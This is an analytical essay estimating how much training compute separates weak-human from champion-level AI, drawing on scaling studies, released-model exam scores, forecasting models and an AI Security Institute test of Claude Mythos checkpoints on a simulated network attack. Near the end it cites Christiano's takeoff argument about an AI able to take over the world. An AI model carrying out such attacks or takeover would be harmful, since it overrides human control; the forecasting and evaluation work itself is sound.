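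There is less evidence from larger models, but it is consistent. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.26 with the cosine schedule and 46.20 with a linear cooldown. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues could run only a short comparison on 12 billion tokens, and the losses matched.

Branching saved about half the compute in their own experiment. For the much larger set of models behind Chinchilla, they estimate that it would have reduced the total from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate assumes that each model is trained for 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs would process 70 tokens per parameter in total. One run of 25 tokens per parameter, plus a 10% cooldown for each of the three shorter lengths, would process 29.5, or 42% as many tokens.

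Branching removes the error from the learning-rate schedule, but the model's size is still fixed. In the earlier example, cooldowns at both human levels would give a width of 0.90 OOMs for that model. The family width is 1.06 OOMs, and the remaining gap comes from the fixed size. To close it, the experimenter has to train models of several sizes, branch cooldowns from each, and take the best finished model at each budget.

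The cooldowns also have to be alike. Developers sometimes change the data for this phase, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. If only the model at the top of the range gets better data, the effect of the data will look like a gain from compute. Even with the same data, some benchmark scores jump during the cooldown. Hägele and colleagues saw this on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, but not clearly on another question-answering benchmark. On a test like MMLU, a run's progress could therefore look especially sudden if its only cooldown falls inside the human range.

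Runs can also end at different learning rates. Lowering the learning rate to zero on a cosine schedule improved the loss but reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 46.26 to 45.88. The difference is small, but the schedule with the lowest loss may not give the best scores.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* extends the approach to longer runs, using the theory to adapt a schedule to runs 1.5 to 4 times the original length. It tests this on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. Changing the length of the cooldown for the longer run brought only small benefits. This is some evidence that measuring the width of the human skill range does not require perfectly tuned cooldowns at its two ends.

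### Separate runs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, adds another difficulty because results vary a lot between runs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the fullest experiment of this kind in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents in StarPilot, the space shooter that Hilton and colleagues had studied using checkpoints, and in Craftax, a survival game with several levels to explore.

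They first worked out how the learning rate and batch size should change with compute. At seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP, they tried seven values of each on four model sizes. They then fitted trends to the best values and used the trends to configure the main experiment. Poor settings at the small budgets would make the width too small, as they did for small language models.

The main experiment used six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP, with 4 to 11 model sizes at each. Every configuration had ten runs with different random seeds. The learning rate fell linearly to zero by the end of each run, and only the final agent received a rating. Zheng and colleagues fitted a parabola at each budget to find the best model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done.

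Neither game has opponents, so the Elo scale is based on comparing agents' scores. Each agent played the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game. On each version, the agent with the higher score counted as the winner, and a tie counted as half a win for each agent. The Elo ratings are calculated from these win rates, with an agent that acts at random set to zero.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
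| Elo per OOM along the frontier | 241 | 224 |
| Exponent for optimal size | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best Elo at 10^18 FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Measured Elo at 10^19 FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At these rates, two levels of play 500 Elo apart would have a family width of 2.1 OOMs in StarPilot and 2.2 in Craftax. The study has no ratings for checkpoints from the middle of a run, so it gives no single-run widths to compare with these.

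Zheng and colleagues' exponent for optimal model size in StarPilot is lower than the 0.54 and 0.65 that Hilton and colleagues found for the game's two difficulty modes. This is consistent with Hilton and colleagues' doubts about using checkpoints, but Zheng and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm and measured model size by compute per frame instead of parameters. If agents in these games follow the same kind of formula as language models, an exponent of 0.44 implies a limiting ratio of 0.56.

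The straight lines in the table were fitted to results at budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, their predictions were 41 points too high in StarPilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 10^19 FLOP, they were about 80 points too high in both. On the fitted lines, 80 points correspond to 0.33 and 0.36 orders of magnitude of compute, so the agents trained with 10^19 FLOP were only as strong as the lines predict for a bit less than half that compute.

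That could mean the frontier is getting flatter. From 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, agents of the predicted size gained 210 Elo in StarPilot but only 123 in Craftax. If gains in Craftax really slow that much, a human range near the top of the scale would be nearly twice as wide as the fitted slope implies. But Zheng and colleagues trained only one model size at 10^19, with settings extrapolated from budgets at least a hundred times smaller. A better size or better settings might make up some of the shortfall.

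Only a single size was tested, presumably because of the compute required. The search for good settings at 10^17 FLOP per run covered 196 combinations with five seeds each, or about 10^20 FLOP in total. The ten runs at 10^19 FLOP used about the same amount in total.

Craftax also has a range of compute over which the best model size does not grow steadily. Zheng and colleagues compared two sizes and found the larger one ahead at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again at 10^15. They attribute this to agents first learning to fight enemies and later learning to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward. The entrance to the first dungeon is open from the start, so agents stop fighting once they can find it. Because they replace one skill with another, they don't need extra capacity, and the smaller model benefits from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

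This stretch lies below the budgets used for the Elo lines, so it does not affect the slope of 224. But if a human level fell inside it, the least compute needed to reach that level would depend on whether the experimenter had included the smaller model. A slope fitted over a longer span would hide this dependence.

These Elo figures can't yet be converted into SDs of human skill per OOM, because no human players have been rated on the scale. The best StarPilot agents at 10^17 FLOP averaged 32 points, compared with about 20 for a person according to Hilton and colleagues, but the playing conditions may differ. Adding people to the scale would be fairly simple, because they wouldn't have to play against the agents. A weak player and an expert could each play all or a sample of the 1,024 reserved versions, and the same comparison of scores would give each a rating.

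## Whether equal loss means equal skill

Converting a width in loss into a width in skill requires assuming that a large model stopped early and a small model trained for longer have the same abilities if their loss is the same. All the widths calculated earlier for language models depend on this assumption, because the calculations use a fixed loss for each human level.

Loss is an average, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on every question in an exam, while model B gives it 90% on half the questions and 1.1% on the other half. Both have an average loss of 2.30 on the correct answers. With one attempt per question, A gets 10% right and B gets 46%. With 20 attempts and a reliable way to pick out a correct answer, A solves 88% and B solves 60%.

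*The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument. Methods that pick the best of several answers need a model with good coverage, meaning one that puts enough probability on good responses, and loss can be a poor guide to how well a model does with these methods. Equal loss therefore doesn't guarantee equal skill, but models with equal loss could still be equally skilled in practice.

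### Prompted models trained on the same data

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using checkpoints from OPT, a set of language models from Meta. The models came in six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two solved examples in each prompt. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped.

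The curves separated when plotted against compute. For the same number of FLOP, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest. This would be expected if the larger models were too big for the compute they had used. The largest model finished with 1.7 tokens per parameter and the 1.3-billion-parameter model with about 230, so the test compares large models stopped early with small ones trained for a long time.

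The match was imperfect, and individual tasks fluctuated much more than the average. Xia and colleagues also generated texts to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The smallest model kept improving at predicting these texts during training, while the larger models mostly got worse, so models with equal perplexity don't make identical predictions.

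In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of tasks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, exams and school mathematics. On each set, all three sizes followed the same curve of score against loss. On the exams and mathematics, all three scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

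They then trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each with a cosine learning-rate schedule that ended when its run did. The scores of these finished models again fell largely on common curves, and their mid-run checkpoints showed the same trend with more scatter. This is the most direct evidence that a checkpoint and a finished model with equal loss have similar skill. But the 28 models scored close to chance on the exams and mathematics, so the evidence covers only the eight easier sets of tasks.

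Du and colleagues found one exception in published results for Meta's LLaMA models. During the first 10% of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused the difference, but couldn't check without the checkpoints. The exception matters here because the lower mark for a single-run width often comes from an early checkpoint of a large model. If the lag is real, the run reaches that mark later than expected from its loss, and the range is narrower when measured by skill than by loss.

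### Unpredictable scores and different data

Test scores often don't improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined another group's results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or at some point got worse as loss fell.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the assumption that equal loss means equal skill. If models of every size suddenly improve at the same loss, their scores are hard to extrapolate, but models with equal loss still have equal skill. Lourie and colleagues themselves accept that models of different sizes with the same loss tend to perform alike. The irregular tasks cause a different problem, because a model may pass a human level on them and later fall below it, or stay near it for a long time.

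The comparison makes sense only if the data stay the same. In one of their examples, models trained on a collection called RedPajama reached good scores on a question-answering test at a higher loss than models trained on another collection, C4, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the training data determine how loss on one dataset relates to loss on another or on a test. Model size, optimiser settings and even the type of network generally made little difference.

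*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models with equal loss have equal skill, provided the training data are fixed, and calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence. Both widths compared here meet that condition, since the single run and the separately trained models use the same training method and data.

### Differences after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. The evidence that equal loss means equal skill is weaker for fine-tuned models.

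Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated three kinds of artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained networks of different sizes to fill in missing words until many had almost reached that loss. Then they trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representations to test how useful they were for other tasks. At the same loss, larger networks improved performance by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text. Training for longer also helped, even after the loss had stopped falling.

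Their explanation is that the better networks are in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. Random noise in training pushes a network towards these regions. A larger network has more such regions available, because it can reproduce any smaller network and many others.

These results don't contradict the experiments with prompts. Networks at the lowest possible loss make almost the same predictions, so they would also answer prompts in almost the same way. Their differences appear only when someone trains a new classifier on their representations or fine-tunes them. Liu and colleagues add that it isn't currently practical to train on real large-scale text until the loss is this close to its minimum. It is also unclear whether these differences would widen or narrow the measured human range, since a large model stopped early has the advantage of size and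 a small one trained for longer has the advantage of extra training.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more training can even make a model worse after fine-tuning. The study compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instructions, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its training compute, or 0.3 OOMs, brought no benefit after fine-tuning.

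To find the cause, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. The longer a model had trained, the more it was damaged by a fixed amount of random noise added to its parameters, or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighed the gain from longer training.

This probably matters little for the family width, because compute-optimal language models use around 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B got worse only beyond about 2,500, and Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The models at risk are small ones trained far past the compute-optimal ratio. The earlier example's 2.9-billion-parameter model, sized for the bottom of the range, needed about 11 trillion tokens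 to reach the top, or 3,800 per parameter. After fine-tuning, it might never match the skill of the model at the top.

How the developer fine-tunes also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the harm by switching gradually from the old data to the new, or by mixing in some of the old data throughout. With these methods, the most heavily trained checkpoint gave the best result on one set of instructions. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fine-tuned models on three sets of science questions, and the best heavily trained models still beat the compute-optimal ones.

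The learning-rate schedule may cause a larger problem for comparing checkpoints with finished models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) report in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that lowering the learning rate leaves a model in a sharper, less flat region, and that the model then forgets more during fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained at a constant rate could do worse than the others before fine-tuning but best after it. An unfinished checkpoint with a higher loss than a finished model might therefore be more skilled once both are fine-tuned. If so, the usual penalty for taking the lower mark from an unfinished checkpoint would shrink or reverse.

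Other training settings can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Models with lower loss usually performed better on later tasks. But in three of the five groups, some models with similar losses performed differently, and three groups included models that performed worse than others despite having a lower loss.

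### The collapse of normalised loss curves

Another set of experiments concerns how loss itself changes during training. The nearly identical rescaled curves mentioned earlier come from *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, in which Qiu and colleagues trained networks of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict small images or the next move in records of chess games. They rescaled the curves with

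normalised loss = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

where x is the fraction of the run's compute used so far, L(x) is the loss at that point and E is the irreducible loss. Every curve then ends at 1.

Qiu and colleagues call the match between sizes "collapse". The match was closer when the learning rate fell to zero. For up to the last half of training, curves for different sizes then differed less from each other than the original curves from repeated runs of one size did. Each learning-rate schedule produced its own common curve.

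The match depends on how the amount of data grows with model size. For chess, the best number of tokens grew as N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters. Using N^1.2 instead raised the final losses only slightly but clearly disrupted the collapse. If the usual loss formula holds, an exponent of 1.02 gives a limiting ratio of 0.50 for an oversized model, about the same as for ordinary text.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to language models of practical size at the chip company Cerebras. The loss curves of the Celerity models, which range from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, collapsed when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule and optimiser timescale, which is the share of the run over which the optimiser in effect averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama-2 models did not collapse,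 because these settings varied between model sizes.

When loss curves collapse, one run's curve gives the shape of every curve in the family, because on a log-log plot the curves differ only in position. In the earlier example with both exponents at 1/3, a compute-optimal run's reducible loss after a tenth of its compute is 1.6 times its final value. The ratio at that point would be the same for a run with a hundredth as much total compute.

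Collapse alone does not show how far to move the curve, because normalising gives every run the same end point. The slope could show this for a compute-optimal run with a constant learning rate, since it matches the frontier's slope at the end of the run. But collapse does not show that a run is compute-optimal, because curves also collapse when every model trains for the same multiple of its compute-optimal length. Celerity includes models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, and treating the end of such a run as compute-optimal would make the family width in the example 1.6 times too large. A falling learning rate steepens the curve near the end, which could make the estimated width too small instead.

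The final losses of two small runs are enough to calculate the frontier's slope if the irreducible loss, E, is known, and three are enough if it isn't. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size needs only a hundredth of the compute.

Collapse doesn't provide a reliable value for E either. Qiu and colleagues got the best match by subtracting their estimate of E, but Bergsma and colleagues got theirs by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything. This disagreement matters because the family width between two losses depends on E.

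A collapsed curve also doesn't show where human levels fall. The chess experiment measured how well the networks predicted moves that people had made, including bad ones. A network that predicted an average player perfectly would have a very low loss but still play like an average player.

### What this means for the two widths

For prompted models trained on the same data, equal loss is a good enough guide to equal average skill. If skill follows loss exactly, the single-run width and family width differ only because of model size and the learning-rate schedule, and the earlier calculations also apply to skill.

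Small departures from this rule change the measured width only slightly. If an early checkpoint of a large model needs 25% more compute to reach the lower human level than its loss suggests, but no extra compute is needed at the upper level, the single-run width shrinks by 0.1 OOMs.

A larger departure could change the order in which models pass human levels in different tasks. A job such as software engineering requires several abilities, and a model reaches the median practitioner's level only once it has all of them. If large unfinished models and small finished ones learned these abilities in different orders, a large and a small model could have the same loss while only one was ready for the job.

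So far, models seem to learn skills in a fairly stable order before fine-tuning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that a range of simple skills emerged in a consistent order across model families and sizes, with combined skills appearing after the simpler ones they depend on. Xia and colleagues also concluded that OPT models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. Simple skills are very different from professional work, though, and fine-tuning can change which of two checkpoints is better. To measure the width of the human range for models as people use them, an experimenter would have to fine-tune every checkpoint and every finished model in the same way before comparing them with people.

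## Successive models released by developers

AI companies release finished, fine-tuned models, and have often tested them on exams that people also take. Most of these models come from separate training runs, each usually using more compute than the last. A developer's successive releases are therefore the closest thing to a model family at the largest budgets, where training dozens of compute-optimal models to measure the width of the human skill range would cost far too much.

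### Why releases are not a clean family

Models in a family share one training method, but developers change their algorithms and data between releases. Suppose a new model uses ten times as much training compute as the old one, and better algorithms and data make each operation three times as effective. The gap is then 1.48 OOMs of effective compute. Counting only training compute gives a gap of 1 OOM, and a rate in SDs per OOM that is 48% too high.

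Post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, changes too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by fitting their scores on 38 benchmarks with

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, comes out at 2.09 on this scale. The company's o3-mini, a much smaller model trained to reason at length before answering, comes out at 2.29. So the order of released models by capability can differ from their order by size.

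The fit does not assume any relationship between capability and compute. It can therefore compare models with different training methods fairly, but we can't calculate how many OOMs of compute separate two models from the scale alone.

Developers also train many models past the compute-optimal length, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. If the weaker of two models wastes a larger share of its compute in this way, the measured gap in compute is too small and the rate too high.

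The largest practical obstacle is that developers no longer publish most of their compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Developers also keep some of their strongest models for internal use. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that including such models can change the trend. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models to its public ones raised an estimate of the speedup in its progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

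### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research starts with two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He took the percentile each model would have reached among human test-takers, converted it into standard deviations (SDs) from the mean, and subtracted GPT-3.5's result from GPT-4's. For example, a rise from the 40th percentile (0.25 SDs below the mean) to the 83rd (0.95 SDs above it) is a gain of 1.2 SDs. He used GPT-4's results without image input, since GPT-3.5 could not read images.

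The gains in the table come from Greenblatt. The last two columns show them divided by each end of his range for the gap in effective compute.

| Exam | Gain in SDs | SDs per OOM if the gap is 1 OOM | SDs per OOM if the gap is 1.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| SAT (college admission), reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRE (graduate admission), quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
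| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AP calculus (advanced high-school course) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Greenblatt summarises this as around 1 SD per OOM "with big error bars". The choice of exam matters more than the uncertainty about compute, since the gain on AP calculus is almost four times the gain on the SAT. Some of the gains probably understate the improvement, because GPT-4 was already close to the top of the scale on one of the GRE tests and, without images, couldn't answer every question on some exams.

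The range of 1 to 1.5 OOMs comes from indirect evidence. Outside estimates put GPT-3.5's training compute at about a tenth of GPT-4's, and OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for it. Greenblatt infers that GPT-3.5 was probably about ten times smaller and trained for about as long. With a tenth of the compute, a compute-optimal model would have been about three times smaller and trained for about a third as long. GPT-3.5 was therefore smaller than the optimal size for its training compute, presumably to keep running costs down.

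The loss formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If GPT-4 was compute-optimal and both exponents are 1/3, GPT-3.5 used about 1.5 times as much compute as it needed for its level of skill. That adds 0.19 OOMs to the gap, bringing it to 1.19. The rest of Greenblatt's range could reflect better algorithms and data in GPT-4.

Another difficulty is that the SDs come from different groups. People who take the LSAT or an advanced calculus exam are not a sample of lawyers or mathematicians. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs within professions with SDs among wider groups, but he doubts that this matters much compared with the other errors.

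He found a similar rate for OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3, each about 1 SD better than the one before on the competitive programming site Codeforces and on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks o1 used roughly ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as o1-preview.

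All of these models are now several generations old. The comparisons show how quickly OpenAI's models gained skill between 2022 and 2025, but the rate may have changed since.

### What the figure of 1.2 includes

Greenblatt's central figure is about 1.2 SDs per OOM, but he estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute also allows three times as many copies of the model to run, each 1.25 times as fast, so together they do 3.75 times as much work. A developer who put the whole increase into skill should gain more than 1.2 SDs, though Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much more.

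GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on the exams, but it cost about 20 times as much per token, so a developer could run fewer copies on the same hardware. Greenblatt has in mind a different case, in which better algorithms raise skill and lower running costs at the same time. Comparing these two models can't show how much of each improvement a developer would get in that case.

Greenblatt's figure is a little above 1 partly because of evidence from human brains. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average have about 12% more brain volume and score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add 6 SDs. If brain volume corresponds to model size, and a developer splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly between size and data, the rate falls to 3 SDs per OOM. He gives this comparison little weight because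 he expects automated AI research to continue roughly at the rate seen so far in machine learning.

Greenblatt also considers measuring skill by rank instead of SDs, with each OOM improving a model's rank twentyfold. The choice makes a large difference near the top of a profession. In a field of 2 million, the distance from rank 2,700 to the best practitioner is 1.9 SDs. Covering it takes 1.6 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM, but 2.6 OOMs when measured by rank. He prefers SDs overall, but suspects that they make progress look too fast around the level of the best humans.

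### Why the figure for Go is higher

Greenblatt's reading of a single AlphaGo Zero run gives about 4 SDs per OOM, more than three times his figure for language models. The difference between following one run and comparing separate models could explain this gap, but it isn't necessarily the cause.

That difference in method is probably too small to explain it. By the loss formula for language models, a single run of even a far too large model takes about half the width that a family of separately trained models takes to cross the same range, so following a single run could raise a rate of 1.2 to about 2.4 at most. With the exponent for optimal model size in Connect Four, the maximum would be 3.2. With an exponent as high as the one Hilton and colleagues estimated for Dota 2, it would be 5, but they warn against relying on that estimate. The rough correction for AlphaGo Zero's large early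 network lowered its rate to 3.0, which is still 2.5 times the rate for language models.

The two estimates also differ in almost every other way. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can generate as many practice games as needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned mostly from text, and the exams tested subjects that this text happened to cover.

Search could account for much of the gap, if Greenblatt is right that AlphaGo Zero would have gained closer to 1 SD per OOM without it. But OpenAI's reasoning models also use extra compute on each answer, and they gained only about 1 SD per OOM of training. So extra computation before answering doesn't always produce a rate as high as the one in Go, although written reasoning works very differently from tree search.

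The endpoints aren't comparable either. The Go range runs from about the 1,000th-best player to the best, while the exam results compare the models with ordinary applicants and students. If skill doesn't rise by the same number of standard deviations per order of magnitude of training compute at every skill level, rates measured over these two ranges could differ even within one field.

Finally, the two figures use different units. The Go figure uses training compute for one unchanging algorithm, all of it spent on making a single program stronger. The figure of 1.2 uses effective compute, and part of the benefit goes to copies and speed. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes, so subtracting 1.2 from 4 doesn't give the error from using a single run.

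### The AI Futures Model

Forecasters already use a rate of this kind. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI research. One part of the model converts effective compute into SDs of research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It does so in two steps:

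z = k · log(E) + c

taste = 3.7^(z/3.1)

E is effective compute, and z is how many SDs the AI is above the median human researcher. The slope k sets how fast z rises with E, and the constant c depends on a guess about how good the AI's taste will be when it can first automate all of a company's coding. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Each SD therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

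If the slope k is constant, the width between any two human levels is their distance in SDs divided by k. The developers estimated k from how quickly past AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures, so the estimate has the same weaknesses as comparisons between released models.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) also changed the conversion to research taste. After seeing a forthcoming evaluation from P-Zero Research, Eli Lifland raised his median for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his multiplier for top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead chose a slope of 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his at 3. All else equal, Kokotajlo's slope makes the human range 23% narrower than Lifland's.

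In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. The tasks all had answers that the evaluators could verify, which is often not true of researchers' decisions about what to work on.

The other step, converting SDs to the value of experiments, has even less evidence. In a survey with 12 responses, the estimated gain per SD was about the same near the top of the field as across its whole upper half, which supports the formula within the human range. But at 9 SDs above the median, the formula implies that experiments are about 45 times as valuable as a median researcher's, and there are no people at that level to compare with. The developers do include an upper limit on taste, though, which eventually flattens the curve.

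### What effective compute measures

In August the AI Futures Project also changed the default measure on the model's website from effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled and continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. One reason was that effective compute can't be defined without a measure of capability. To say how much compute an older method would need for "the same result", someone has to decide when two results are the same. The project also doubted that a single amount of training compute still determines what a model can do.

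The AI Futures Model assumes that the index rises by the same number of points for every OOM of effective compute. Converting to SDs therefore effectively compares two measures of capability, and the number of OOMs depends on how many points each OOM is assumed to add. One calculation with the model put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 4 OOMs of effective compute. If the true figure were 3, the same gain in skill would imply a human skill range 25% narrower in OOMs.

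### Criticism of the model

It may be a mistake to treat research taste as a separate skill with its own slope. A simpler forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), does without it. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its version, the share of research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

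f = σ(v · (log E − log E_half))

where E_half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is the steepness. Going from 20% to 99% of tasks takes half as many OOMs if v is twice as large. This avoids converting compute into human SDs, but someone still has to choose v, so the uncertainty about the width moves to a different parameter.

Taste may also depend on more than effective compute. Researchers develop judgement by running experiments, and what they learn becomes less useful as the field moves on. If AI systems work the same way, two models with the same effective compute could differ in taste because one had learned from more experiments.

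Lifland and colleagues also criticise how their original model set the effective compute required to fully automate coding. It used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI can complete. They call the weaknesses of this method "huge", because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough and forecasters disagree strongly about how the trend will continue. In August they added two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue.

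METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts with the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They considered several explanations, including wrong parameters and parts missing from the model, but reached no firm conclusion.

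This miss doesn't show that the slope was too low, because METR estimated how much capability Anthropic gained per unit of time. Faster progress could come from more effective compute each month or from more skill per OOM, and only more skill per OOM would narrow the human range in OOMs.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying the data could help competitors. After METR's report, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected AI to make human researchers obsolete during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

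### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A direct measurement at the frontier would require testing the same model at different points in its training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, came close to this in 2026. It had two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10.

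These results don't give a width, because the difference in training compute between the two checkpoints isn't public. If the newer checkpoint used 10% more compute than the older one, the gap would be 0.04 OOMs. If it used twice as much, the gap would be 0.30 OOMs, and the rate of improvement per OOM would be about a seventh as high. The newer checkpoint may also have had different post-training, in which case some of the improvement would not come from extra training compute.

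Ten attempts per checkpoint are also too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. To place either checkpoint in the human range, the institute would also need to know how often typical and top security specialists complete the same attack.

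## Which width bears on how fast a developer crosses the range

A developer's first weak-human model and first champion-level model are usually different models, and the earlier one is smaller. The time between them therefore depends on the family width and on how quickly the developer's compute grows. The time one run spends inside the range depends mostly on the run's length.

### The argument from growing budgets

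Suppose the training method stays the same, and the compute a developer can afford for its largest run grows by g OOMs a year.

1. When the budget reaches C_low, the family's minimum for the bottom of the range, the developer can train a weak-human model. The best choice is a fairly small one.
2. The developer can't train a champion-level model yet, because that takes at least C_top.
3. The budget has to grow from C_low to C_top, and the distance between them is the family width, W.
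4. At g OOMs a year, this takes W/g years.

Training takes time, so each model arrives somewhat later than its budget. This delay cancels out if the two runs are about equally long.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument about money in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. (Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.) Christiano argues that if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth someone's while to raise half as much six months earlier. That money would have paid for an AI that could radically transform the world and earn enormous profits for those six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety institute MIRI, criticised the essay in 2021 and then debated it with Christiano in writing.

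A training budget that doubles every six months grows by 0.6 OOMs a year. A model trained six months earlier has half the compute, which makes it 0.36 SDs weaker if skill rises by 1.2 SDs per OOM, or 1.35 SDs weaker if it rises by 4.5 SDs per OOM. The earlier model is "slightly worse" only if the rate is low.

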